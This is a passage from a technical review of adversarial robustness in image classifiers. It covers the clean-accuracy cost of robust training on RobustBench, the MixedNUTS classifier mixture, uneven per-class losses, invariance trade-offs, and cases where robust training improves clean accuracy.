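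The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10 but add 3.5 points to the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, where only 10 of 38 matches are direct. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because every match there is direct. Only two of the 184 networks were more accurate than their ordinary match, both by 0.4 points or less.

These averages describe the leaderboard's history better than they show how much clean accuracy a good robust network loses today. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list goes back to 2018 and includes four networks with a robust accuracy below 2%, which lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The measured loss also depends on the baseline. *VanillaBench* uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the one on RobustBench scores 94.78%. However, many robust networks were trained on extra or generated images that the ordinary networks they are compared with did not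 have, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

The accuracy gap is larger when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary classifiers. On average, the robust networks were 12.0 percentage points less accurate in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test and 17.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, but the best ordinary network has 91.0%.

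### How small the cost can get

The best CIFAR-10 networks lose much less than the average. RobustBench lists these results at 8/255:

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
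| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 10 million generated | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With the same design, the loss in ordinary accuracy fell from 5.1 points in 2019 to between 1.1 and 2.3 points in 2023. The top network is also only 1.1 points below the ordinary one, though it is far larger and had 300 million additional images. The trend fits the argument that much of the loss comes from limited data.

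Another approach combines the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one without changing either network. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs both on the same picture and averages their class probabilities, with weight α on the robust classifier. Before averaging, it sets the ordinary classifier's probability to 1 for its most probable class and 0 for all others.

When the two classifiers disagree, the robust one's answer is used if its top probability exceeds the probability it gives the ordinary classifier's choice by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. Suppose the robust classifier gives an unaltered image of a cat 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". The difference of 0.1 is below the threshold, so the ordinary classifier's correct answer is used. Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary classifier choose "dog" with full confidence. If the robust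 classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the difference of 0.85 is above the threshold, so the final answer is still "cat".

The mixture works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. *MixedNUTS* exaggerates this difference without further training of either network. It rescales the robust network's scores, pushes low ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that large gaps between the top two scores grow and small ones shrink. The transformation has three parameters, and a search over 512 combinations takes under ten seconds on a laptop once an attack has produced the necessary examples.

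On CIFAR-10, the mixture has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. RobustBench lists two robust networks of similar size, trained on 50 million generated images, with clean accuracies of about 93.3% and robust accuracies of 70.69% and 71.07%. Compared with these networks, the mixture gains about 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues report a better trade-off on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 7.86 points in clean accuracy and a loss of 0.87 points in robust accuracy.

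The lost robustness comes from attacked images that the robust network labels correctly but by too small a margin. The mixture also has to run two large networks, a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16, on every image. It is harder to test because rounding the ordinary classifier's output removes its gradient. Bai and colleagues designed attacks to get around this, which lowered the mixture's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.08% under standard AutoAttack to 69.71%. An earlier mixture, which used a third network to set the weights, has almost the same clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 68.06%.

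### Losses that the average hides

A fall in average accuracy may be spread very unevenly across classes. If clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 8 points, each of the ten classes may lose 8 points, or two may lose 40 points each while the others lose nothing. The example of Tsipras and colleagues gives a reason to expect some unevenness. Robust training discards weak features, which should reduce accuracy most on classes that have no reliable feature.

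RobustBench and *VanillaBench* publish only averages, so their figures don't show differences between classes. Yang and colleagues warn that a classifier could almost lose the ability to recognise a rare class without a noticeable change in its overall accuracy. They suggest the stricter goal of preserving accuracy on each class separately. For a medical classifier, a drop in accuracy on the class for a dangerous disease could matter more than the average over all the others.

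### Ignoring changes that matter

A robust classifier can also be too stable, ignoring input changes that should affect its output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr and others, examines the tension between this error and the opposite one, reacting to changes that should not matter.

Suppose a classifier's only input is a brightness value, and the true class changes from "night" to "day" at 100. With a perturbation limit of 8, adversarial training on a "day" example at 104 trains the classifier to label everything from 96 to 112 as "day", although the true class below 100 is "night". A classifier that does this has perfect robust accuracy on the example but misclassifies real inputs just below 100.

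Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates relevant perturbations, which change the true class, from irrelevant ones, which do not. The usual measure of robust accuracy compares each of the classifier's answers with the original label, so it counts a correct response to a relevant perturbation as an error. Liu also defines a measure that compares the answer with the true class of the altered input, as SCORE does. This measure is fairer but rarely practical, because someone would have to label every altered input.

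Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737 between the two closest MNIST training digits of different classes. At any limit above 0.37, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can keep the original label for both. Problems can start well below this limit, because a person may see a different digit long before the image matches another one in the data set. Bartoldson and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, even changes within the standard limit of 8/255 sometimes alter what a picture shows. A network that kept the original label on such pictures would score higher, even though the label was no longer correct.

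### Benefits on unaltered data

Robust training sometimes improves clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few MNIST images, adversarial training worked like data augmentation and made the network more accurate on new digits. Even with the full training set, clean accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.41% at an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 0.5, although it fell to 97.79% at a limit of 2.5. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

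The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the type of change. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture. Accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. With unlabelled images added to the training data, the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%. A rotated truck is still a plausible photograph of a truck, so learning to recognise it also helps with new photographs.

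Robust networks respond to patterns that people can recognise, as shown by large adversarial changes as well as by input gradients. When Tsipras and colleagues used PGD to make changes much larger than those used in training, the altered pictures often looked like real members of another class. Blending such a picture with the original gave a smooth transition from one class to the other. Developers can use these images to see what a network relies on, though Tsipras and colleagues judged them by eye and describe their experiments as exploratory.
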